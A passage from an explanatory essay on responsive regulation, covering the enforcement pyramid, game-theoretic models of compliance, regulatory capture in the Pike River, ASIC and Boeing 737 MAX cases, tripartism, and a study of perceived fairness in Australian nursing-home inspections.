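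Errors are easier to correct if a firm can challenge a decision cheaply and without damaging its relationship with the regulator. A well-designed sanction can also reduce the need for a challenge. A nursing-home inspector from New Jersey told Makkai and Braithwaite that homes rarely appeal against a ban on new admissions because they can end it themselves: "As soon as you fix this, it's lifted."

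## The view that cooperation should come first and sanctions follow

Under responsive regulation, regulators first try to persuade a firm that has broken a rule to comply, and they sanction it only if it won't cooperate. This approach combines the deterrence view, which favours punishing the firm, with the procedural justice view, which favours hearing its side.

### From coal mines to a general theory

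John Braithwaite grew up in Ipswich, a coal town in Queensland where 17 miners died in the Box Flat disaster of 1972. Elias (1984) reports in *War Games*, a review of *To Punish or Persuade*, that Braithwaite had "expected one day to write an angry book about death in the mines". The book he published in 1985 was more detached. It examined 39 coal-mine disasters and attributed them to corporate crime rather than human error or forces of nature, a conclusion that could be read as a case for harsher punishment.

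Braithwaite argued for trying persuasion first. He had found that executives sometimes cared mainly about money and sometimes about doing the right thing. They will exploit a regulator that only persuades when money is their main concern, but they will resent being treated as crooks when they are trying to do the right thing. Punishment is also expensive, and an inspectorate that routinely prosecutes will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Where technology changes faster than the rules, inspectors may have nothing to prosecute and can only persuade. But Braithwaite wanted the regulator to get tough when a firm took advantage of this approach.

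At about the same time, John Scholz reached similar advice in the United States from the opposite assumption, that firms care only about money. John Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, found this agreement encouraging because, if the same approach suits both greedy and conscientious firms, an inspector doesn't need to know which kind they are dealing with. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, built a general theory on the idea and added that most executives are sometimes greedy and sometimes conscientious.

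However, agreement between two theories doesn't show that the advice works. Regulators have since applied it widely, but it is still unknown whether responsive regulation outperforms other strategies on average, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice*, which introduces a review of the research.

### One quarry on the enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite's best-known pyramid has six levels. The width of each level represents its share of the regulator's enforcement work, so most cases should end at the bottom.

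The base of the pyramid is persuasion. The inspector explains how workers get caught in such belts, asks the owner how he would like to fix the problem, and agrees a date with him. Most owners would fit the guard, but this one lets the date pass. The inspector moves up a level and sends a warning letter with a new deadline and the consequences of missing it. The owner misses this deadline too, so the agency imposes a civil penalty, a fine that requires no criminal conviction. He pays and keeps the belt running, because stopping it for repairs would cost him more than the fine.

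The fourth level is criminal prosecution. A conviction brings a heavier penalty and probably a story in the local newspaper. If the belt still has no guard, the agency suspends the quarry's licence and work stops. The last level is permanent revocation, which would put the owner out of business.

Suspension persuades this owner to fit the guard, an inspector checks it, and the quarry reopens. The agency should then move back down the pyramid. It might visit more often for a while, but if the inspector finds a loose handrail on the next visit and the owner seems willing to repair it, the inspector starts with a conversation again.

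The levels vary by industry. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this set might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes, but not banking. They drew a second pyramid for whole industries. At its base, an industry regulates itself. If that fails, the government requires each firm to write its own rules, which officials approve and enforce. The next level is ordinary government rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and the top level is rules with automatic punishment. A trade association that fears the next level has a reason to discipline its own members. John Braithwaite later added a "pyramid of supports", because he came to think that regulators should both correct what firms do badly and build on what they do well.

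### Why persuasion needs a severe sanction behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator with more severe sanctions will use them less. They describe the ideal agency as a "benign big gun", which can treat firms mildly because they know how severely it could punish them.

A firm that expects to negotiate with its regulator can gain by holding out, since delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. The quarry owner saves money each month he goes without a guard if the worst that can happen is another friendly visit. Once he knows that delay leads to a fine, then to court and then to closure, he does better to settle early. The sanctions at the top also deal with people whom no fine will move. Taking away a nursing home's licence, for example, at least protects the residents when the proprietor won't comply. Some regulators told Braithwaite about proprietors who resented being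 given orders so much that they let officials close them down.

A severe sanction isn't enough by itself. If a regulator's only real power is to take a television station off the air, it can't do so when a station breaks a minor rule, because the public and politicians would not accept it. The station knows this and ignores the threat. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such a regulator to a country with nuclear weapons but no army. The middle levels of the pyramid give officials a believable response to every degree of stubbornness.

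Their evidence comes from a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group of agencies had enormous powers and almost never used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks, but commentators described its style as "regulation by vice-regal suasion". This fits the theory, but the study couldn't measure whether these agencies obtained more compliance than others. An agency may leave its powers unused because persuasion works or because it is timid.

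A regulator with weak penalties can also rely on bluff, at least for a time. In the early 1980s, Keith Hawkins observed British water-pollution inspectors whose prosecutions led to trivial fines. The inspectors instead emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court, and tried to make prosecution seem inevitable for anyone who refused to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this could last in a country as litigious as the United States, where a determined firm would soon test the threat.

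### Why escalation is supposed to seem deserved

Under the pyramid, a firm can put its case before it faces a penalty. The quarry owner might have told the inspector that a fixed guard would stop his crew from clearing jammed stones, and they might have agreed on a hinged one. If he instead gave no reason and missed two deadlines, he will find it harder to call the fine unfair. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, explains that coercion is more legitimate when officials have tried dialogue first, so it does less damage to people's sense that they ought to obey the law.

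Escalation also reassures competitors who have paid for their own guards, and it gives more authority to the quarry's safety manager, who may already have been asking for a guard.

Ayres and Braithwaite use an imaginary taxpayer called Smith to illustrate the damage from threatening too soon. While filling in his tax return, Smith thinks of a way to cheat and the trouble it could cause, then remembers that he is an honest man, without ever working out the odds of an audit. Later an auditor finds an innocent mistake, treats Smith as a cheat and threatens to punish him. Smith now wants only to win the dispute. If the auditor had assumed that Smith had misunderstood the rules, Smith would probably have apologised and sent a cheque.

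In this account, perceived fairness affects compliance both at the base of the pyramid, where it makes firms more open to persuasion, and higher up, where it limits the resentment that sanctions cause. But escalation can conflict with consistency, one of the facets of procedural justice. If two quarries are missing the same guard, one may get friendly advice while the other is shut down. The theory justifies this difference on the grounds that both faced the same steps and only their conduct differed. This is convincing if inspectors start every firm at the base and give each the same time to comply, but much less so if an owner gets a third deadline because the inspector likes him.

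### Scholz's game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, analysed enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players has a reason not to cooperate, although both would do better if they did. The firm chooses whether to comply or evade. At the same time, the regulator chooses whether to be flexible, by overlooking trivial breaches and accepting sensible alternatives, or to enforce every rule to the letter. In the illustrative payoffs below, higher numbers are better.

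| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm 3, regulator 3 (mutual cooperation) | Firm 0, regulator 5 (the regulator exploits the firm) |
| **Firm evades** | Firm 5, regulator 0 (the firm exploits the regulator) | Firm 1, regulator 1 (mutual conflict) |

Scholz based the game on two pollution cases in California. In one, a firm and its regulator agreed on changes to production that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have, and at lower cost. In the other, a firm and its regulator fought in court for years, and the firm finally installed the smallest device it could and ran it badly. Even the pair that cooperated were nervous, because the firm had to spend money without formal approval and the agency had to trust the firm's figures. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only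 unofficially and by telephone.

If the two sides meet only once, cooperation fails. The firm does better by evading whether the regulator is flexible (5 instead of 3) or strict (1 instead of 0), and the regulator likewise does better by being strict whatever the firm does. Both therefore end up with 1, although each would have had 3 if they had cooperated.

Repeated meetings can change this if the regulator plays "tit-for-tat", which means being flexible in the first round and then copying whatever the firm did in the round before. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had found that this simple rule did very well in computer tournaments against more elaborate ones. Whether it pays the firm to comply depends on how much the firm cares about the future. Let *w* be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one, so that a payoff of 3 next time is worth 3*w* today. The firm's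 main choices against a tit-for-tat regulator are then worth:

- Always comply: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
- Always evade: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)
- Evade and comply in turn: 5 + 0 + 5*w*² + … = 5/(1 − *w*²)

Complying is at least as good as always evading when *w* is 1/2 or more, and at least as good as alternating when 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, that is, when *w* is 2/3 or more. Axelrod proved that if neither of these plans beats steady cooperation, no other plan does. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat therefore sustains cooperation when the firm weights the next round at least two-thirds as much as this one.

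| Firm's plan | Payoff in each round | Total if *w* = 1/2 | Total if *w* = 2/3 | Total if *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | 6.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| Always evade | 5, 1, 1, 1 … | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Evade and comply in turn | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | 6.7 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

Scholz's own figures, estimated in millions of dollars from the California cases, gave a lower threshold of 1/2. He put the weight for an average industrial company at about 0.8 a year, based on what it costs companies to raise money. That is enough for cooperation in either version of the game.

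However, the result depends on how quickly the regulator finds out what the firm did. If this takes two years instead of one, each round lasts twice as long and the weight falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. With the payoffs in the table, the firm then does slightly better by evading every other round.

Scholz also found that cooperation depends less on the size of penalties than on how differently the regulator treats cooperative and evasive firms. Raising everyone's penalties by the same amount makes no difference. Fining a cooperative firm for trivial breaches, or responding to its good behaviour by demanding more and more, makes cooperation less attractive even to a firm that does not care about fairness. In Scholz's model, firms therefore have a financial reason to care whether a regulator keeps its side of the bargain, but no reason to care whether it is polite.

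### Harrington's model

The economist Winston Harrington asked in 1988 how a regulator could get firms to comply when the law limits fines. In many American states, the maximum for an environmental violation was about $5,000 a day. He proposed sorting firms into two groups by their records and watching one group more closely. If inspectors catch a firm in the lightly watched group breaking the rules, it moves to the closely watched group. A firm in the closely watched group has a chance of moving back when it passes an inspection.

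Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give numbers that show how this works.

| | Lightly watched group | Closely watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine for violating | 10 | 150 |
| Cost of complying | 200 | 200 |

If firms looked only at the current round, none would comply in either group, because complying always costs more than the expected fine. But if 90% of closely watched firms that pass an inspection return to the lightly watched group, a closely watched firm that complies has a 45% chance of returning (a 50% chance of inspection times 90%). In the lightly watched group, it can violate again for an expected fine of only 10, plus the risk of another transfer. If the firm weights the next round at 0.9, being in the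 lightly watched group is worth about 277 more to it than being in the closely watched one. Complying costs it 50 more than violating this round but brings future savings worth about 112 (0.9 × 0.45 × 277), so it complies.

In the long run, this firm spends about 31% of its time under close watch, when it complies, and is inspected in about 29% of rounds. If the regulator instead treated all firms alike, with a 50% chance of inspection and the maximum fine of 300, the expected fine would be 150 and the firm would never comply. Harrington's scheme therefore produces more compliance with fewer inspections and no increase in the maximum fine.

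Under this scheme, however, the firm complies only while it is closely watched. The "good" group therefore consists of firms that are breaking the rules and haven't been caught recently. A firm would comply in both groups only if compliance cost less than 10, the expected fine when it is lightly watched.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 students at Purdue University, whose earnings depended on their choices. With the numbers above, the model predicts no compliance in the lightly watched group and full compliance in the other, but the actual rates were 11% and 63%. The students responded less sharply than predicted, though a company with lawyers and accountants might come closer to the model.

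Evidence from real polluters also suggests that escalation matters. The US Environmental Protection Agency fines repeat air polluters heavily and lists them as "high priority violators". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that ending this special treatment while keeping fines constant would raise the damage from pollution by 164%. The estimate comes from simulating plants' decisions, so it depends on how well the model describes those decisions.

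Harrington assumed that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result may not hold without these assumptions. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation of the same puzzle, in which the regulator tolerates violations in some places to obtain more compliance in others, which is closer to a bargain than to a threat.

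### Tit-for-tat or restoration

Responsive regulation can be read in two ways, which Parker describes as different ways the pyramid works. On the tit-for-tat reading, the pyramid makes cooperation the best option for a firm that calculates its own interests. On the restorative reading, it brings out a firm's sense of responsibility, and the aim is to repair the harm and renew the commitment to comply. In the quarry, an inspector following the first reading would make sure the owner understood the consequences of missing the next deadline. An inspector following the second might ask him who works near the belt and how he proposes to keep them safe.

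Both readings recommend forgiveness. Scholz's regulator forgives so that cooperation brings greater benefits than conflict, while Braithwaite's forgives because treating the owner as a responsible person may help him become one. Scholz sees punishment purely as a deterrent, but Braithwaite also sees it as a lesson about right and wrong. Respectful treatment matters in its own right only in Braithwaite's restorative reading.

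The readings also differ over the first violation. Scholz's regulator retaliates in the round after an evasion, whereas an inspector following the pyramid responds to a missing guard with advice. The pyramid is therefore a form of tit-for-tat only if "evading" means refusing to fix a problem rather than causing it. Under the pyramid, a calculating owner could leave the guard off until an inspector turned up, without risking a fine. Watching a firm more closely after its first violation would reduce this advantage, as in Harrington's model. A regulator could also withhold the chance to correct when a violation does serious harm, as CMS does with nursing homes.

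Ayres and Braithwaite argue for keeping threats in the background, citing psychological experiments in which conspicuous rewards, deadlines or surveillance reduced people's motivation once the pressure had gone. More than 50 studies had examined this effect, but much of the research involved children and students. The effect may also matter less when a company complies by installing equipment, such as a filter, that remains in place after the threat has gone.

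Moral persuasion may also fail if the firm thinks the rule is wrong. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that escalation is more likely to succeed when regulators can align the law and the morality of the people they regulate. A fine can hardly convince the quarry owner that he did wrong if he and every other owner he knows think that guards make belts more dangerous.

### When the theory should work

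Tit-for-tat depends on repeated dealings. A trader who breaks customs rules on a single trip abroad won't deal with that regulator again, so if he cares only about money, he will always cheat. The problem is almost as serious when a regulator oversees a firm permanently but rarely inspects it. Scholz cites figures from the early 1980s showing that the American workplace-safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy division had one for every 63. Many factories therefore had no reason to expect another inspection soon, as a dairy would.

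The regulator must also be able to see what the firm does. Some workplace-safety inspectors told Bardach and Kagan that firms with good records had cheated once inspections became relaxed. Inspectors who can't see violations rely on signs such as a manager's attitude, which is easy to fake. But friendly inspectors may find out more. Braithwaite saw mine safety directors take inspectors aside to point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. The directors hoped an official order would release the money. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted groups such as trade unions to see the regulator's information and join its negotiations, partly to guard against capture.

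The threat of escalation has to be credible, and its credibility depends on politics and reputation as well as law. In 1987, the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal complained that gaps in the law had made the tribunal "a toothless tiger". It still had strong powers in other areas, but newspapers repeated the phrase, and broadcasters may have taken it to apply to everything the tribunal did. A firm that has never seen a regulator escalate also has little reason to believe a warning letter.

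Without forgiveness, a firm that has already been punished gains little by reforming. In Harrington's example, if only 10% of the firms that pass an inspection in the closely watched group return to the other group, instead of 90%, the firm does best never to comply. Scholz makes a similar point about blacklists, which discourage occasional cheating but give firms already on them no reason to stop. Forgiving too readily, however, lets a firm cheat, apologise and cheat again. Ayres and Braithwaite take their maxim for this, "Forgive but never forget", from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Under this maxim, the inspector still talks to the quarry owner about his loose handrail, but does so having read his file.

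## The view that partnership serves the regulated firms

Responsive regulation relies on inspectors to get tough with firms that don't cooperate. Critics of partnership doubt that inspectors will, and think firms know they probably won't. They also argue that a firm is an offender as soon as it breaks the law, and that officials should treat it as one however much it later cooperates.

These charges need different kinds of evidence. Figures on injuries or violations can help show whether cooperation makes firms comply, but not whether it was fair to go easy on a firm that now complies.

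### Offences that nobody calls crimes

Pearce and Tombs (1990), in *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, attacked the idea that corporate law-breaking necessarily has to be regulated differently from other law-breaking. Someone who steals tools from a factory can expect a visit from the police, but a factory owner who illegally removes a guard from a machine can expect advice, even though a worker could lose an arm as a result.

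Keith Hawkins, who had studied British water-pollution inspectors, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally* (1990). He pointed out that companies commit vast numbers of violations, many of which most people would consider minor, and that agencies lack the staff to pursue them all. Officials therefore have to use discretion. This is a good reason for leniency over a late form or a loose handrail, but a weak one when a large company has done serious harm. Kenneth Hayne, a former judge who led an Australian inquiry into banking, refused to accept that scarce resources justified trying "to settle all delinquencies by agreement" (quoted in ifa's *ASIC the best deal maker in town*).

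Steve Tombs and David Whyte extended the criticism from theory to government policy. In *Myths and Realities of Deterrence in Workplace Safety Regulation* (2013), they found it remarkable that governments rely so much on deterrence against ordinary crime while the idea is absent from corporate regulation. The policies do differ, but "absent" is too strong, given the American research on fines for paper mills.

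Tombs and Whyte (2013), in *Transcending the deregulation debate*, argued that responsive regulation has a "logical affinity" with deregulation, whatever its proponents intend. A minister could easily reason from one to the other. If most firms are willing to comply, persuasion will usually be enough, so prosecutions can be rare. If only a few firms are dangerous, inspectors can leave the rest alone, so the government needs fewer inspectors.

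People who hold this view cite Britain as their example. According to The Open University's *How much 'Better' can 'Better Regulation' get?*, the government appointed Philip Hampton in 2004 to review 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities. The Open University's figures cover enforcement between 2003/04 and 2014/15.

| Officials | Inspections | Prosecutions |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | Down 60% (to 2013/14) | Down 35% |
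| Local officers enforcing health and safety law | Down 69% | Down 60% |
| Environment Agency officers controlling pollution | Down 52% | Down 54% |

These falls don't look like a switch from punishment to persuasion. Prosecutions fell about as much as inspections or less, so officials brought about as many prosecutions per inspection as before, or more. This comparison is crude, because some prosecutions follow accidents rather than inspections. Local officers' preventive safety inspections, where much of the persuading would happen, fell by 96%. Responsive regulation depends on repeated dealings with firms, so an agency that hardly ever visits them is not practising it.

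Tombs and Whyte could accept all this, since they claim only that the theory gave politicians a convenient reason for the cuts. That claim is plausible but hard to test, because a government that wanted to spend less on inspectors might have found another reason.

### How capture happens

A regulator can come to serve an industry without anyone taking a bribe. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), Susan Silbey argued in 1984 that American regulation was failing because agencies were so responsive to their constituencies. An inspector who seeks cooperation from everyone he deals with will deal mostly with firms and may never meet the people the rules protect.

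Regulators can be captured because they depend on firms for information. The engineers who design a system know more about it than the official who approves it, so the official may put off a sanction to keep them talking. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the conditions that encourage cooperation, such as repeated dealings between the same people, also encourage capture and corruption. Scholz assumes in his game that the regulator wants compliance. If the regulator mainly wants to avoid trouble, the regulator and the firm can cooperate at the public's expense.

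Shared careers are another route to capture. Agencies recruit from the industries they regulate because few other people understand those industries, and officials may hope to go back for better pay. Makkai and Braithwaite tested this idea by surveying inspectors in the Australian nursing-home programme. They measured whether inspectors identified with the industry, whether they sympathised with the homes' difficulties in meeting the standards, and whether they lacked toughness. These attitudes were distinct, so an inspector could sympathise with a home and still be hard on it. The findings on inspectors' past careers in the industry gave only weak and partial support to the "revolving door" hypothesis. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on particular situations than on inspectors' careers.

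This is a useful warning against assuming that every friendly inspector is captured. But the survey measured attitudes, and it covered an industry of many small homes. A regulator that mainly oversees one giant company is under much more pressure.

Politics is a third route. Ministers control an agency's budget and can change its powers, and a company that provides jobs can complain to them. An inspector may then hold back even if he has no sympathy for the firm. Governments may also favour an industry without being asked. The New Zealand ministry that issued a mining permit for Pike River in 1997 focused on the economic benefits and did not consult the department responsible for safety.

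### Pike River

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand and killed 29 men. Department of Labour inspectors could order improvements, prohibit dangerous work or prosecute, but at Pike River they used only "negotiated agreements", in which the company undertook to put something right (Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, *What happened at Pike River*, 2012). They did so because the department assumed that Pike was a "best practice" and compliant employer (Royal Commission, *Commission's Report*).

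The mine's second exit shows how this worked. Apart from the main tunnel, the only way out was a 110-metre ladder climb up a ventilation shaft. In April 2010 an inspector, Kevin Poynter, told the mine's manager that this was not a suitable escape route and asked for a plan and a timetable for a better one. He considered issuing a formal notice, but feared that the company would win in court because a person could technically climb the shaft. In August he asked again for an exit "as soon as possible". In September the company started cutting coal with high-pressure water, which increased the danger. In November it gave him a memorandum that scheduled the new exit for mid-2011. He found this unsatisfactory and meant to raise it with the company, but the mine exploded before he did.

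Inspectors had also failed to check whether Pike deserved its good reputation. In 2008 the company told Poynter about two methane ignitions, while other people told him there had been at least ten. In January 2010 he asked for three months of accident records and received 41 pages the same day, but never found time to review them. At the hearings, lawyers showed him records of methane surges and of workers disabling safety devices. He was visibly disturbed, and said he would have investigated the disabled devices if he had known about them.

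The department's procedures required every agreement to have a completion date, and normally required inspectors to issue a notice if the company broke the agreement, but the inspectors set no dates. They mainly failed to escalate, although this began with an untested assumption that the company was cooperating. The commission thought that an effective regulator would probably have banned the water-jet mining until there was a usable second exit. The lack of a second exit probably made no difference to the men's chances of survival, but the ban would have given the company time to improve its ventilation and control of methane.

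Neil Gunningham, who co-wrote the research on American truckers, had reached a much kinder conclusion with David Neal in an earlier review for the department. They found it "striking" that the inspectors only ever negotiated, and considered whether they had been captured, but decided that the inspectors had never needed to be tougher because the company never resisted. They also judged Poynter's handling of one serious injury, which led to no prosecution, "entirely consistent with the precepts of responsive regulation". However, they worked from the department's files, without access to Pike's managers or any documents written after the explosion.

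The commission rejected their view of the company. Pike expressed good intentions and then did little, which the commission regarded as resistance. This disagreement exposes a weakness in the enforcement pyramid. If inspectors escalate only when a firm is openly defiant, a firm that is polite but slow to act can stay at the base indefinitely.

An overstretched agency that fears losing in court may help a careless firm as much as a captured one would, and "capture" may be the wrong word for what happened at Pike River. Two inspectors were responsible for 969 mines, quarries and tunnels across the country. The department was warned that another disaster was possible, but it refused a request for a third inspector. The commission blamed the department for failing to support its inspectors and did not blame the inspectors themselves. A later investigation, described in Engineering News' *Pike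 River report assigns no blame*, urged regulators to focus on reducing harm instead of worrying about risks to their own organisation.

### The Australian banks

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates how financial companies treat their customers. Companies often reported their own breaches to it, as supporters of cooperation would hope, but ASIC's response was a problem. According to Hayne's *Final Report* (2019), its starting point appeared to be "How can this be resolved by agreement?"

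Several companies had charged customers for financial advice they never received. ASIC announced an investigation in April 2015 and published a report in October 2016. In April 2018, a few days before Hayne's commission first heard evidence on the matter, ASIC accepted formal undertakings from two large banks. That September, almost three and a half years after announcing the investigation, it began the first civil penalty case listed in Hayne's chronology. Some companies may have kept charging the fees until the commission examined the matter in public.

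ASIC seems to have assumed that a company willing to negotiate had accepted that it was in the wrong. But Hayne found that companies negotiating at length over how to repay customers were unwilling to accept this. He also thought ASIC had failed to recognise that repaying customers might cost a company much less than it had gained from the breach.

When ASIC did impose penalties, they could be trivial. It issued four infringement notices to the insurer AAI over advertising that ASIC alleged was misleading. AAI denied this but paid the $43,200 to end the matter. AAI had collected $426 million in premiums from the advertised policies in the relevant year, about 10,000 times as much. On the deterrence view, this penalty would achieve nothing, and it can hardly have persuaded a company that still thought it had done nothing wrong.

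Hayne thought that a regulatory pyramid was consistent with the strongest response to serious breaches by large companies, "and that is what has been missing". So he found a failure to escalate here too. But he also objected to how ASIC first responded to breaches. He wanted it to ask "Why not litigate?" whenever it considered a breach, and to let a court decide the consequences unless the public interest required otherwise. For serious offences, this reverses the advice to start with persuasion. In its response to the report, ASIC said it had already adopted "Why not litigate?" as its enforcement stance.

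Hayne warned that an unconditional preference for negotiation makes an agency vulnerable to capture. He considered giving ASIC's civil penalty cases to a separate body to remove that risk, but decided to let ASIC try to reform first. His evidence shows that ASIC was too ready to make deals, but is less clear about why. ASIC's remit was enormous and litigation is slow and uncertain, so even an agency with no close ties to the banks might have preferred to settle.

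### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the software used only one at a time.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft as safe, lets manufacturers do some of the certification work. The FAA authorised some Boeing employees to act on its behalf while Boeing continued to pay them. This arrangement relies on the employees to put the FAA's interests first and report what it needs to know. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly, but didn't pass them on to the FAA. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety.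 Congressional investigators, quoted by Good Morning America, said this was to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

The FAA therefore did not make its own thorough check of the system that mattered most. The threat of escalation was little help before the first crash, because officials can't respond to a problem they don't know about. The fault lay in the form of cooperation, since the FAA had delegated part of the checking to Boeing. An inspector who persuades a quarry owner to fit a guard to a belt can still inspect the belt himself.

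Other failures look more like capture. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports a finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The FAA also let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months after the first crash, until the second, although it knew there was a danger and had the power to ground the fleet.

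The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes the FAA's poor oversight to "regulatory capture". Democratic staff wrote the report, and the head of the FAA denied that the certification system was broken, though he accepted that it could improve. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the FAA's rules. If so, partnership produced compliance in the objectivist sense but not a safe aircraft. A regulator that relies on a firm's expertise to judge its products may also rely on that expertise to write the rules, so counting violations will not reveal every kind of capture.

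### Bringing in a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture is tripartism, which gives a public-interest group a full part in enforcement alongside the regulator and the firm. In a mine or factory this could be a trade union, and in pollution cases an environmental group. The group would have three rights:

- to see all the information that the regulator has
- to sit at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate
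- to sue or prosecute under the same law if the regulator fails to act

Each right makes it harder for an inspector to keep favouring a firm. A firm that wins over the inspector must also win over the group, and an inspector who ignores a broken promise risks exposure. Since the firm could also try to capture the group, Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

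Harry Bell, a former chief inspector of coal mines, heard about the methane ignitions at Pike River in 2008 and telephoned Poynter to say that work in the tunnel should stop until the company improved the ventilation. Bell was happy for the company to know who had complained. Poynter questioned the company but didn't stop the work, because he believed the law gave him no grounds to. The miners had also complained about the second exit. Under tripartism, their union could have seen the missing deadlines and gone to court itself.

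The commission recommended a similar but narrower reform. Unions would appoint expert "check inspectors" to act for all workers, including non-members. These inspectors and trained worker representatives could stop operations when workers were in immediate danger, and the regulator could remove an inspector who misused the power. Some mining companies opposed the idea.

Tripartism works best where the people at risk are organised and can see the danger. Miners, for example, know whether they could climb a ladder in an emergency. Airline passengers could not have evaluated MCAS, and many bank customers presumably didn't notice that they were paying for advice they never got. Groups acting for them would need expert staff and somebody to pay for them. British workplace-safety law already relied on trade unions to put pressure on employers, which left workers exposed wherever unions were weak.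 Firms may also be less frank if a campaigning group takes part, so using tripartism to remedy capture could deprive the regulator of some of the information that made cooperation attractive.

Colin Scott, a scholar of regulation, once criticised John Braithwaite's work for putting the state at its centre. In a later chapter, he withdrew much of this criticism, saying he had misread the work. Governments and critics have paid more attention to the pyramid than to tripartism. But tripartism was the main protection against capture that the pyramid's designers proposed, and an agency that adopts only the pyramid leaves it out.

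### When cooperation works but may still be unjust

Suppose two nursing homes neglect their residents in the same way. One director apologises and agrees a plan with the inspectors, while the other disputes their findings and hires a lawyer. Both homes meet every standard within two months, but only the second pays a fine. In this case, cooperation has brought the first home into compliance without regulatory capture.

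The legal scholar Karen Yeung would still object, because she judges negotiated enforcement by constitutional principles as well as by its results (*Securing Compliance*, 2004). She argues that officials who treat firms according to their attitude violate equality before the law. The homes committed the same offence and did the same harm, and being disagreeable is not an offence. Large firms can also afford staff who know how to sound cooperative.

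Supporters can reply that courts also consider attitude, commonly giving lighter sentences to offenders who plead guilty or make amends. A firm's response to a violation is also evidence of how it will behave next, and a regulator has to protect future residents as well as punish past neglect. But an inspector may make such a decision in a private meeting, whereas a court usually passes sentence in public, after the offence has been admitted or proved, and a higher court can correct the sentence.

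On the procedural justice view, a firm that thinks the inspectors are wrong should be able to say so, because voice and correctability are both part of fairness. If inspectors treat a legal challenge as a sign of a bad attitude and escalate, they punish the firm for using the rights that are supposed to make it trust them. They could avoid this by treating an honest challenge as neutral and escalating only when a firm ignores a decision that stands.

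The comparison with ordinary offenders is harder to answer. Shoplifters can't usually expect the friendly visits and agreed compliance plans that firms get under a partnership approach. Supporters of restorative justice would offer thieves similar treatment, which would remove the inequality by being gentler to everyone. Prosecuting more firms would also reduce the inequality, but workers' health would suffer if frightened managers then hid hazards.

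An agency could answer part of the objection by announcing which offences it will always take to court, such as a breach that causes a death, even if the firm shows remorse. When it settles other cases, it could publish its reasons so that competitors and victims can see whether similar firms got similar terms.

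## Does perceived fairness change how firms behave?

Most research on procedural justice concerns individuals dealing with the police or the courts. Makkai and Braithwaite's 1996 study of nursing homes was the first statistical test of whether managers' views of a regulator's fairness affect what their organisations do. Few researchers have tested this since, and their results conflict.

### Fairness, voice and praise in nursing homes

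In 1987 the Australian government took over nursing-home inspections from the states and introduced 31 standards, which covered matters such as health care, privacy and safety. Inspectors visited 410 homes around the four largest cities and later returned to 341 of them. Makkai and Braithwaite then posted a questionnaire to the 238 directors of nursing who had been in charge throughout, and 197 replied. The main analysis covers 192 homes.

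The researchers combined directors' responses to nine statements about the inspectors into a score for overall perceived fairness, from 0 to 10. The score left out accuracy, which they had measured earlier by asking whether directors agreed with each rating. Directors accepted 28.5 of the 31 ratings on average, and their agreement was almost unrelated to their views on voice or impartiality.

Makkai and Braithwaite tested whether homes improved more when their directors thought the inspectors were fair. They predicted each home's score at the second inspection, controlling for its first score and other differences, such as the state where it was located and the time between visits. They also tested two rival explanations. The first was fear of punishment, measured by directors' estimates of how likely and how severe five sanctions would be, from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence.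 The second was praise, measured by inspectors' reports of how often they used eight kinds of encouragement, such as giving a home credit where it was due.

| Measure | Extra standards met for each one-point rise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall perceived fairness | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Inspectors' praise | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Expected punishment | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The standard error indicates how much an estimate could vary by chance, and researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they take it seriously. Only the estimate for praise is that large. A home whose inspectors were one standard deviation more generous with praise than average met about 1.5 more standards at the second inspection. Since the inspectors described their general habits, the result is unlikely to reflect praise for homes that were already improving, though an inspector who visited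 many such homes might have got into the habit of giving praise.

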